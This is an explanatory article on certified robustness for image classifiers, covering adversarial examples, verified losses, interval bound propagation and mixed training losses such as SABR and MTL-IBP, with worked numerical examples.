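# Certified robustness bounds as training targets, and how little they guarantee

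## What a robustness certificate is and why a model can be trained on one

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model keeps giving the same answer when its input changes a little. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture, score each possible label, and answer with the highest-scoring one. In certified training, engineers compute a provable limit on the model's worst error and adjust the model to lower that limit. A provable limit is less likely than an ordinary test score to improve for reasons that have little to do with the property people care about, but how much less likely depends on exactly what the proof covers.

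### Adversarial examples and norm balls

Interest in such proofs dates largely from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network mislabel images by adding changes that a person can hardly perceive (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). They searched for the changes that most increased the network's error, and the same changes could also fool a second network trained on different images. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example.

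Any exact claim about resistance to such changes must specify which changes count, which security researchers call the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, include in it the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A certificate covers every permitted input, whatever the adversary knows, so its threat model is just the set of permitted changes. For images, the usual choice lets every pixel change by at most a fixed amount, written ε, for instance 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The largest change to any pixel is one measure of the distance between two images (called a norm), and all the images within distance ε of an original make up a norm ball of radius ε. This choice assumes that such a small change never alters what the picture shows, so the right label is the same everywhere in the ball.

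Random testing is a poor way to find failures in the ball. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An adversary who searches deliberately isn't limited by those odds, so what matters is the worst case in the ball.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training problem. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the right label y a poor score, averaged over many labelled images x. They put a maximum inside the average:

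minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in the ball around x of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The maximum in the brackets represents an attacker searching for the altered image on which the network has the highest loss, and the minimum outside represents an engineer choosing parameters that keep even that loss low. If the bracketed loss is small enough, no permitted change to the original image can fool the network, because the loss is at least as small at every other point in the ball.

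### Limits from below and from above

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that computing this maximum exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the computation required can grow extremely fast as networks get larger. Engineers therefore train on an approximation, which can be either an upper or a lower bound on the maximum.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the ball. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the ball and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the final point is the adversarial loss. Since that point is only one member of the ball, the true worst case is at least as bad and may be much worse.

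A verifier overestimates the set of outputs that a network can produce from inputs in the ball. This set has an awkward shape, so *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) encloses it in a larger, simpler region and bounds the worst output in that region using a modified backward pass through the network. The region contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot, so the bound can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. Such a bound is called sound, and the loss computed from it is the verified loss. Propagating an interval for each unit through the network gives a cruder enclosure and another sound bound.

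Wong and Kolter reported both limits for the same networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In both cases each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Proved upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
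| MNIST, certified training | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified training | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

Wong and Kolter's bound is tight mostly for networks that they trained to make it tight. The true worst-case error of their certified digit network on those test images is between 4.11% and 5.82%. For the ordinary digit network, the proof gives only the trivial bound of 100%.

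### What optimization does to each limit

The two limits complement each other when the network is fixed, but training changes the network in whatever way lowers the loss. The adversarial loss can fall because the worst case improved, or because the attack no longer finds a worst case that hasn't changed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss under a particular attack "obscurity", and warned that models may do better against the attack by widening this gap. One defence in their study, which cleaned up each image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet photographs under the attack its designers had chosen. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the cleaning step and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

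*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them left attacks without a useful gradient, which PGD uses to choose the direction of each step. Attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, all within the threat models that the defences' designers had stated.

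One of the seven bears directly on training. Its designers replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, which removes the gradient, and trained the network against an attack built for that encoding. Under that attack, the network's accuracy was 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30% with a different attack. Plain adversarial training, without the encoding, kept roughly 50% at that radius, so the original score had made the weaker network look much more robust than the stronger one.

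Attack-based training doesn't always go wrong like this. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for their networks. Uesato and colleagues tried a very different kind of search on such a network, and it found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. Such a network still has no proof of robustness, though. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study, so it is not evidence that certified defences survive strong attacks, and the case for those defences rests on the mathematics.

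If training brings the verified loss on an image down to 0.1, the true worst-case loss on that image is at most 0.1, however the model was trained. The true loss need not fall at every step. For example, the bound can drop from 3 to 2 while the true loss rises from 1 to 1.5. But the true loss can never exceed the bound, so pushing the bound low enough forces the true loss down too. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that a model that survives one attack may still fail against a stronger or unseen one, while formal verification doesn't depend on the attack.

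### From a low loss to a proof

A loss is a number and a certificate is a yes or a no. The link between them takes a few lines. For an input with right label y, let the margin over a wrong label k be the score of y minus the score of k. The network answers correctly when every margin is positive. The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, has a convenient form in terms of margins, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses:

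loss = log(1 + the sum over all wrong labels of exp(−margin))

The logarithm is natural. For each wrong label, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the ball. Substituting these bounds for the margins in the formula gives the verified loss. Smaller margins mean a larger loss, so the verified loss is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball.

Suppose the verified loss is below log 2, about 0.693. Then 1 plus the sum is below 2, so the sum is below 1. Every term in the sum is positive, so each term is also below 1, and exp(−margin) is below 1 only when the margin is positive. Every lower limit on a margin is therefore positive, and the network provably gives the right label throughout the ball. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves the same threshold for a single input in terms of probabilities. A cross-entropy below log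 2 means that the network assigns the right label a probability above one half, which no other label can match.

The argument extends to a whole dataset. An image that the verifier cannot certify has at least one lower limit at or below zero, and its verified loss is then at least log 2. If a share u of the images lacks a certificate, the mean verified loss is at least u × log 2, and so

share without a certificate ≤ mean verified loss ÷ log 2

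If the mean verified loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the images lack a certificate. An attack within the ball can succeed only on those images, so the error under any such attack is also at most about 10%.

A low verified loss is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary. With ten labels and ten nearly equal scores, an image can have a verified loss close to log 10, about 2.3, and still have every margin positive. The inequality also guarantees no certificates until the mean loss drops below log 2, about 0.69. Above that point, the mean loss can fall while the number of certificates falls too. For example, two images with two possible labels might have verified losses of 5.0 and 0.6, so only the second has a certificate. If training moves the losses to 3.0 and 0.8, the mean improves from 2.8 to 1.9, but that certificate is lost. In practice, researchers train on the loss and then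 count certificates separately, often with a slower and tighter verifier.

### Why correctness has to count

Stability alone is easy to get. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input. No adversary can change its answer, so every input gets a certificate of stability, yet the classifier is useless. Its average certified radius can also be misleadingly high, because its few right answers hold at any distance.

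Certified accuracy, the field's main metric, closes this loophole by counting an input only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that the answer holds throughout the ball. With ten equally common labels, a constant classifier is stable on every input but has a certified accuracy of 10%. The verified loss also penalizes constant classifiers, because it measures margins from the true label. The lowest mean loss a constant classifier can reach on these labels is log 10, far above log 2.

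The protection depends on knowing the true label, which is available for a test set but not when the classifier is used on new images. For those, a verifier can only prove that the classifier would give the same answer for every nearby image. Cullen and colleagues stress that an image an adversary has already altered can receive such a certificate for a wrong answer.

### Goodhart's law and three conditions

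Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target may stop measuring what it used to. *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) gives the example of a country that pays for dead cobras, which leads people to breed cobras to kill. Accuracy under a fixed attack had a similar problem in 2018.

The forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* describes more exactly when a faulty target does little harm. For an agent that learns from an approximate reward, the harm stays small if the reward is neither much too high for the agent's own behaviour nor much too low for good behaviour. A sound verified loss never makes a network look better than it is, but it can make a good network look bad when the verifier is too loose to prove the network's robustness, and training then steers away from that network. This is probably one reason certified training reduces accuracy. In Wong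 and Kolter's clothing experiment, error on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%. Some of that increase is due to robustness itself, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still reports a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy for the best certified models than for models trained against attacks.

The claim that the score cannot rise without the property is true only if the bound is sound as computed, the specification matches what people want, and the result holds on data not used for tuning.

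A verifier can issue a false certificate even when the theorem behind it is correct. Wong and Kolter's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a verifier is a program that may round carelessly or contain a bug.

The specification is the formal statement that the certificate proves, here that every image in the norm ball gets the label y. People want more than this: a classifier that nobody can fool. Wong and Kolter themselves pointed to specially made glasses that defeat face recognition, and to plain rotations and shifts that mislead image classifiers. A ball of small pixel changes covers none of these. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited" but defend them, arguing that a model without even this much robustness almost certainly lacks it in more realistic settings.

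Wong and Kolter's training guarantee covers only the training images, and the log 2 inequality covers only the images included in the mean. A certificate for one image is a theorem about that image, whether or not the model was trained on it. The share of test images that get a certificate is a statistic, and it predicts performance on future images only if the test set played no part in choosing the training settings. Readers often cannot check this, because most publications on certified training do not report the aim or procedure of their tuning, as Kaulen and colleagues found. When they retuned the leading methods under one common procedure, they found less recent progress than earlier papers had suggested.

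## Interval bound propagation, or training on the bound itself

Training on a verified loss requires a sound bound that is fast enough to recalculate at every training step. Four groups published such bounds between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The error rates they reported now matter mainly as history, but the leading methods still use the crudest of the four bounds, an interval for each unit of the network.

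### The first bounds that people trained on

A network alternates linear layers with a nonlinear function. In a linear layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The nonlinear function, usually ReLU, then acts on each unit separately. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Linear layers are easy to bound, but ReLU is hard because a unit may be on for some images in the ball and off for others, and a large network has far too many on-off combinations to check one by one.

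Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, handled networks with a single hidden layer. If each pixel moves by at most ε, a margin can fall by at most ε times the largest sum of its absolute slopes with respect to the pixels anywhere in the ball. In these networks, the slopes depend on the image only through which hidden units are on. They bounded the sum by letting each unit's slope take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no image in the ball produces. Maximizing over these values is still about as hard as a classic NP-hard problem, so they relaxed it further into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. The resulting bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation covers every image. They added it to the ordinary loss as a penalty and trained an MNIST network with 4.2% test error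 and a proof that no attack of radius 0.1 could push the error above 35%.

Wong and Kolter's method, which gave their digit network a proved limit of 5.82% at the same radius, could handle several layers. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, the graph of its output is a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising to 1. Wong and Kolter allowed any output in the triangle whose corners are the two ends of that line and the bend. If the input cannot change sign, the line has no bend and the unit adds no looseness to the bound. Finding the worst output under these looser rules is a linear program, and their method uses a backward pass to compute a valid bound on the answer without solving the program. The digit network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

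Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, borrowed a technique for proving facts about computer programs that tracks sets of possible values through a calculation instead of single values. They gave several rules for doing this, with different tradeoffs between speed and precision, and used them to train large networks with robustness certificates. One shape they used for these sets is the zonotope, a slanted box that also represents which units rise and fall together.

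Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that axis-aligned boxes, which don't track how neurons' values depend on one another, could beat more precise methods at most of the radii they tested.

### The interval rules

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit a lower and an upper limit. For a linear layer it is easiest to store the limits as a centre μ and a radius r. If the layer has weights W and constants b, then

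new centre = W × μ + b

new radius = |W| × r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because the worst case for each input depends on the sign of its weight: an output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. For ReLU, the rule is to apply the function to both limits, so an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 becomes one from 0 to 0.5.

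The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network forward twice. On a small digit-recognition network, Gowal and colleagues found that one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training against PGD attacks, and 2 minutes with a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

Gowal and colleagues also avoid an unnecessary loss of precision by merging the subtraction of scores into the last layer and bounding the margin directly. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 2, the right label scores 3h and a wrong label scores 2h. Bounding the scores separately gives a minimum of 3 for the right label and a maximum of 4 for the wrong one, so the worst margin is −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1.

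### A worked example

Take an input (0.5, 0.2) and let each coordinate move by up to 0.12, so that x₁ lies between 0.38 and 0.62 and x₂ between 0.08 and 0.32. There are two labels. Network A has the margin

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both sums stay positive in this region, so both units are always on and the margin is 2x₂. Its true minimum is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, so the network is robust here.

In the interval calculation, the first unit has centre 0.7 and radius 0.24, so it lies between 0.46 and 0.94. The second has centre 0.3 and the same radius, so it lies between 0.06 and 0.54. The lowest margin these limits allow is 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08. The verified loss is log(1 + exp(0.08)), or 0.734, which is above the threshold of log 2 (0.693), so there is no certificate.

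The error arises because both units depend on x₁. The first unit reaches 0.46 only when x₁ is 0.38, and the second reaches 0.54 only when x₁ is 0.62. No input does both, but the calculation keeps only a separate interval for each unit, so it can't rule out the combination.

Network B has the margin 2 ReLU(x₂). It equals network A everywhere in the region, so no attack could distinguish them, but its interval bound is exactly 0.16 and its verified loss is 0.616, so it gets a certificate. Training on the interval bound still favours B, because the bound depends on how easy a network is to analyse as well as how robust it is.

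Suppose both units in A multiply x₁ by a weight s that starts at 1. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.16 − 0.24s. As s falls from 1 to 0.5, the bound rises from −0.08 to 0.04, which is enough for a certificate, and the verified loss drops from 0.734 to 0.673. The true worst margin stays at 0.16 throughout, so the verified loss can improve without any gain in robustness. A was already robust at s = 1, but the interval bound was too loose to prove it. The certificate at s = 0.5 is valid because the verified loss never fell below the true worst-case loss of 0.616.

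However, the preference for B has a drawback at other inputs. Where x₂ is larger than x₁ and both are positive, A's margin is x₁ + x₂, so A still uses x₁, which B ignores everywhere. Raghunathan and colleagues saw it as an advantage of upper bounds that an optimizer tends to avoid models for which the bounds are loose, but the bound is loose for A, which is as robust as B at this input.

### Raising the radius gradually

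In an untrained network the intervals are usually very wide. Consider a layer in which each unit has 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The signs largely cancel when computing the centres, which stay about the same size from layer to layer, but nothing cancels when computing the radii, so each layer multiplies them by ten. ReLU can halve that factor, but four such layers would still multiply the original radius by about 600.

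Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with a radius of zero, at which the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise it slowly. For digits they trained normally for 2,000 steps and raised the radius over the next 10,000, out of 60,000 in all. For CIFAR-10 they spent half of the 100,000 steps on the increase. They also began with the ordinary loss alone and shifted weight to the verified loss over the same period, usually until each counted for half. (The sum of the two halves is not itself a bound on the worst case, but the verified loss is never more than twice that sum.)

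The gradual increase was necessary. On MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network that Gowal and colleagues trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would score by answering "1" for every test image. This is probably because, when the intervals are huge, the quickest way to lower the verified loss is to shrink the weights until the output barely depends on the image.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the increase originally took hundreds of passes over the data, and Shi and colleagues later shortened it with better starting weights and an extra penalty. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter bound for the last step of the calculation early in training, then switched to pure intervals.

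The best training radius is often larger than the radius in the final test. For example, the digit network that did best at radius 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

### How tight the intervals become

Interval bounds are very loose for ordinary networks but surprisingly tight for networks trained on them. For each network, Gowal and colleagues compared the error that PGD found with two upper bounds on the error, one from intervals alone and one from a much slower solver that can settle most cases exactly and counts the rest as errors.

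| Data and radius | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Upper limit, slow solver | Upper limit, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

At the larger radii, the interval results are less than half a percentage point worse than the solver's. In a small experiment with 13 points in a plane, Gowal and colleagues plotted the network's true set of outputs inside its interval box, and the box shrank towards the set during training. The tightness comes from training, as with the weight s above, and may not carry over to other verifiers. Gowal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a network trained with one verification method was easy to verify only with that method, which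 is why they used the slow solver to compare methods.

By that comparison, IBP was well ahead at large radii. The best earlier upper bound on error was 19.32% for digits at radius 0.3 and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some of the earlier figures came from looser verifiers, which exaggerates the gap, but IBP stayed ahead when Gowal and colleagues retrained and re-verified the competing method. IBP's error bound was 8.05% on the digits, compared with 26.92% for the competing method, and 67.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.21%.

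They also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using all 1,000 classes with the photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The proved upper limit on its error at a radius of 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for always guessing the same class. The network misclassified 84.04% of unaltered photographs, compared with 48.84% for one trained normally, so the result shows little more than that the method runs at that scale.

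### Why tighter bounds often train worse

One would expect a tighter bound to be a better training target, since it would, for instance, have certified network A. A zonotope tracks how x₁ moves both units together, so the movement cancels in the subtraction and the bound is 0.16. Wong and Kolter's triangles are exact here too, because neither unit changes sign. Training on either bound would not push A to become B.

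In practice, training on tighter bounds has mostly produced networks with worse certified robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe this pattern as consistent, and Kaulen and colleagues find that the best current results come from training on interval bounds.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues proposed that a bound's continuity and sensitivity matter in training, as well as its tightness. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and uses the slope of the loss to predict the effect of each step. That works badly if the bound jumps when a weight changes slightly (a discontinuity) or swings widely (high sensitivity).

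They tested this on a five-layer digit network by tracking several bounds as the weights changed, and then measured the same properties during certified training. CROWN, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, had the most discontinuities because its lower line can switch when the limits on a unit's input change slightly. If the input can range from −1 to 0.99, CROWN uses the flat line at zero, and the lower limit on the unit's output is 0. If the input can range from −1 to 1.01, CROWN uses the rising line, and the lower limit falls to −1. The true minimum output is 0 in both cases. An interval also gives 0, and it changes smoothly enough for gradient descent to follow.

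DeepZ, a method based on zonotopes, has no such jumps, but Jovanović and colleagues found that it was highly sensitive from very early in training. That would explain why it trains badly despite its tight bounds.

Melis and colleagues summarize a second account, from Mao and colleagues, in which training with intervals, unlike training with other bounds, improves "propagation tightness", or how closely the boxes follow the true range of values as they pass through the layers. For network A, the true margin ranges from 0.16 to 0.64 and the interval from −0.08 to 0.88, so the true range is half as wide as the interval. For network B, the two widths are equal. Training with intervals creates strong pressure to close that gap, because any gap raises the loss. Training with a tight bound creates much less pressure, so it can produce a network that only a computationally intensive verifier can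 certify. Mao and colleagues also warn that too much of this pressure worsens the trade-off between accuracy and certificates.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that the paradox always holds. On CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, a follow-up by Wong and colleagues had a proved error limit of 46.11%, better than the 49.98% that Gowal and colleagues reached with intervals. Differences in compute also complicate the comparison. Intervals take little compute, so Gowal and colleagues could train larger networks and try many more settings, and they could not run the competing method on their largest network. They reported that IBP also won at equal network sizes, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It is harder to judge from outside how well the competing methods were tuned.

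### What interval-certified networks cannot express

Training can make intervals tight only if some choice of weights both computes the required function and gives tight intervals. For some simple functions, no such weights exist in a network with one hidden layer.

Where x₁ is larger, the function max(x₁, x₂) has slope 1 in the x₁ direction and 0 in the x₂ direction, and these slopes swap across the line x₁ = x₂. A ReLU network changes slope only where units switch on or off, so a network that computes this function must have units that switch exactly on that line. Each of these units contributes a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or of ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the multiples of the first kind sum to p and those of the second sum to q, the slopes swap correctly only when p + q = 1, so at least one of p and q is ½ or more.

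Suppose it is p (the other case is a mirror image). Where x₁ is larger, these units contribute −p to the slope in the x₂ direction. The total slope in that direction must be 0, so other units contribute +p. The interval rule adds the absolute values, so it counts at least 2p, which is 1 or more, for the x₂ direction, even though the function doesn't change in that direction. The x₁ direction adds at least another 1. For a small enough box of radius r, the interval therefore extends at least 2r to either side of its centre, while the function varies by only r.

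This directly weakens the certificates for a classifier with the margin max(x₁, x₂) − t, where t is a fixed threshold. Close to the decision boundary on the affected side of the diagonal, intervals can certify at most half of the true radius, no matter how the one-hidden-layer network is built.

This argument covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it leaves open what a deeper network could do. It is also about computing a particular function, while a classifier only needs the margin to have the right sign. The margin ReLU(x₁ − t) + ReLU(x₂ − t) − δ, with a very small δ, gives almost the same labels, and its interval bounds are exact because nothing cancels. Whether a network can restate a real image task in this way, and how large it would have to be, are empirical questions.

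Interval training seems to substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval-trained network in the table misclassified 50.51% of them, compared with 16.66% after ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues noticed that most weights in the first layer of their robust networks were close to zero, and took this as a sign that IBP "strongly limits the capacity" of a network. They recommended larger networks to compensate, but intervals grow faster in larger networks, which makes it more important to increase the radius slowly.

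### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output scores by more than L × d, with both measured in straight-line (ℓ2) distance. The margin between two labels then changes by at most √2 × L × d, so an input with margin m has a certified radius of m ÷ (√2 × L), which takes one forward pass to compute. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid L, because ReLU never increases distances. For ordinary networks this product is usually too large to be useful, and Wong and Kolter found layer-by-layer bounds of this type many orders of magnitude looser than their own. Designers therefore build or train the layers so that each one stretches vectors little or not at all. These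 certificates suit ℓ2 distance much better than the pixel-by-pixel limits used so far. A digit image has 784 pixels, and if each moves by 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, so a certificate for the pixel limit has to cover an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* lists Lipschitz bounds among the techniques that work best for the ℓ2 norm, along with randomized smoothing (a certificate from majority votes over noisy copies of the input).

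## Mixed losses, where the training target is no longer a bound

Interval training produces networks that are easy to verify but make many mistakes on unaltered images, while attack-based training produces more accurate networks that are hard to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD attacks at a radius of 2/255. It correctly labels 88.23% of unaltered test images, and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. But a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Kaulen and colleagues collected figures for an interval-trained network from 2021, which has 66.84% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.85% certified accuracy.

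Since 2022, the leading methods for ordinary ReLU networks have combined both approaches in one loss. At small radii they certify more images than interval training and make fewer mistakes on unaltered ones. But the combined loss isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't imply a certificate.

### SABR: intervals over a small box

In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) proposed applying the interval rules to only a small part of the norm ball. Their method, SABR, first runs a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss. It then places a box of radius λε around that point, where ε is the radius of the ball and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the box sticks out of the ball, SABR moves it inwards until it fits. SABR then computes the loss from the interval bounds on this box. With λ = 1, the box fills the ball and the loss is the ordinary verified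 loss. As λ approaches 0, the loss approaches the adversarial loss.

Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is centred on −1. If it can move by 0.5, it stays negative and the output is 0. If it can move by 2, it ranges from −3 to 1 and the output can be anything from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues found that most units in trained networks are off, and proved that in that case the average output width grows faster than the input width.

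Network A from the previous section shows how this preserves accuracy. Its true worst margin is 0.16, but the interval bound over the whole ball is −0.08. An attack lowers x₂ to 0.08, and with λ = 0.25 the small box keeps x₂ between 0.08 and 0.14. Over this box, the interval rules give a lowest margin of 0.10. The loss is 0.644, compared with 0.734 for the whole ball and 0.616 for the true worst case. If both units multiply x₁ by a weight s, the bound on the margin is 0.16 − 0.06s instead of 0.16 − 0.24s. The pressure to stop using x₁ is therefore about a quarter as strong.

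In that example the attack finds the worst point. When it doesn't, the loss can be far too low. Take a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin

1 − ½ ReLU(−x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

The margin falls gently to 0.5 at x = −1 and steeply to −1 at x = 1, where the network misclassifies the input. An attack that starts to the left of 0 moves to −1 and stays there. With λ = 0.2, the small box runs from −1 to −0.6, the lowest margin in it is 0.5, and the SABR loss is 0.474. That is below the log 2 threshold for a certificate, but the true worst-case loss is 1.313. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that SABR doesn't generally give a sound bound for the whole ball.

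### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

A simpler recipe works about as well. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed MTL-IBP, which uses the loss

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × verified loss

where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The true worst-case loss also lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss, but its position is unknown, so the sum can be above or below it. In the one-input example, the adversarial loss is 0.474 and the verified loss over the full interval is 1.701. The sum reaches the true loss of 1.313 only if α is at least 0.68.

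The sum still gives a weak guarantee, because the adversarial loss is never negative and the verified loss is therefore at most the sum divided by α. With α = 0.5, a sum below 0.35 on an image implies a certificate, but with α = 0.01 the sum must be below 0.007. Weights of about 0.01 work well at small radii. Melis and colleagues, whose loss has a similar form, used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

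De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if adjusting one parameter moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss up to the verified loss. SABR's loss is expressive, with λ as the parameter. Besides MTL-IBP, they tested CC-IBP, which mixes the margins instead of the losses, and Exp-IBP, which mixes the logarithms of the losses. All three matched or beat the best results of the time, and they concluded that expressivity matters more than the specific formula.

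In tests of SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, a loss closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily work better, contrary to a common assumption. The best α depends on the verifier used after training, because a stronger verifier can certify networks trained with less weight on intervals, and those networks keep more of their accuracy. Some engineers also run the attack over a larger ball than the one they will certify, and then even the adversarial part is no longer a lower bound on the worst case. These losses are heuristics that people chose because the resulting networks score well.

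### Leaving the proof until after training

The certificates now come from a complete verifier run on the trained network. A typical one, α,β-CROWN, first tries bounds that are quick to compute. If they fail, it picks a ReLU unit whose input can change sign and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each case is easier to bound because the unit is linear there. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved a positive margin in every case or found an altered image that the network misclassifies. In the one-input example, splitting on the second unit isolates the inputs between ½ and 1, where the margin drops to −1, and the verifier rejects the network despite its low SABR loss.

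Each split can double the number of cases, so researchers set a time limit and count unsettled images as uncertified. A misleading loss can waste training time and produce a bad network, but it can't lead to a false certificate.

A mixed loss is less useful for monitoring progress. Melis and colleagues consider it impractical to use an unsound loss to choose between versions of a network, so they average the weights from different points in training instead.

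### Learning from a teacher that has no certificates

Two methods from 2026 also use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Each teacher has the same architecture as its student and learned only from attacked images, so it is accurate but almost impossible to certify. One of these teachers is the network with 1.2% certified accuracy described at the start of this section.

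De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the student's activations on altered images and the teacher's activations on the originals, both taken just before the last layer. The penalty mixes the distance at an attacked image with an interval bound on the largest distance anywhere in the ball. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports averages over six training runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it raised them from 41.31% to 43.86% and from 26.45% to 27.61%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about one point, while certified accuracy stayed at about 35%.

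Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, keeps the teacher out of the interval calculation. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same label probabilities as the teacher gives the original, and adds the ordinary verified loss with weight α. They suggest this is a smoother target. The usual adversarial loss always falls as the margin grows, so it pushes margins up without limit, while the imitation loss is lowest when the student's margins equal the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% accuracy on unaltered images.

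It's hard to tell whether CC-Dist or AD-CERT is better. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their set-up at 2/255, it certified 59.80% of images, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. But they used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher from De Palma's, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. De Palma's own CC-Dist runs averaged 64.43%, so most of the gap probably comes from the set-up.

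### What happens when every method gets the same tuning

*CTBENCH* (2024) compared the main methods in one library, using the same training schedule, the same verifier and systematically tuned settings. Almost every method beat its published results, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

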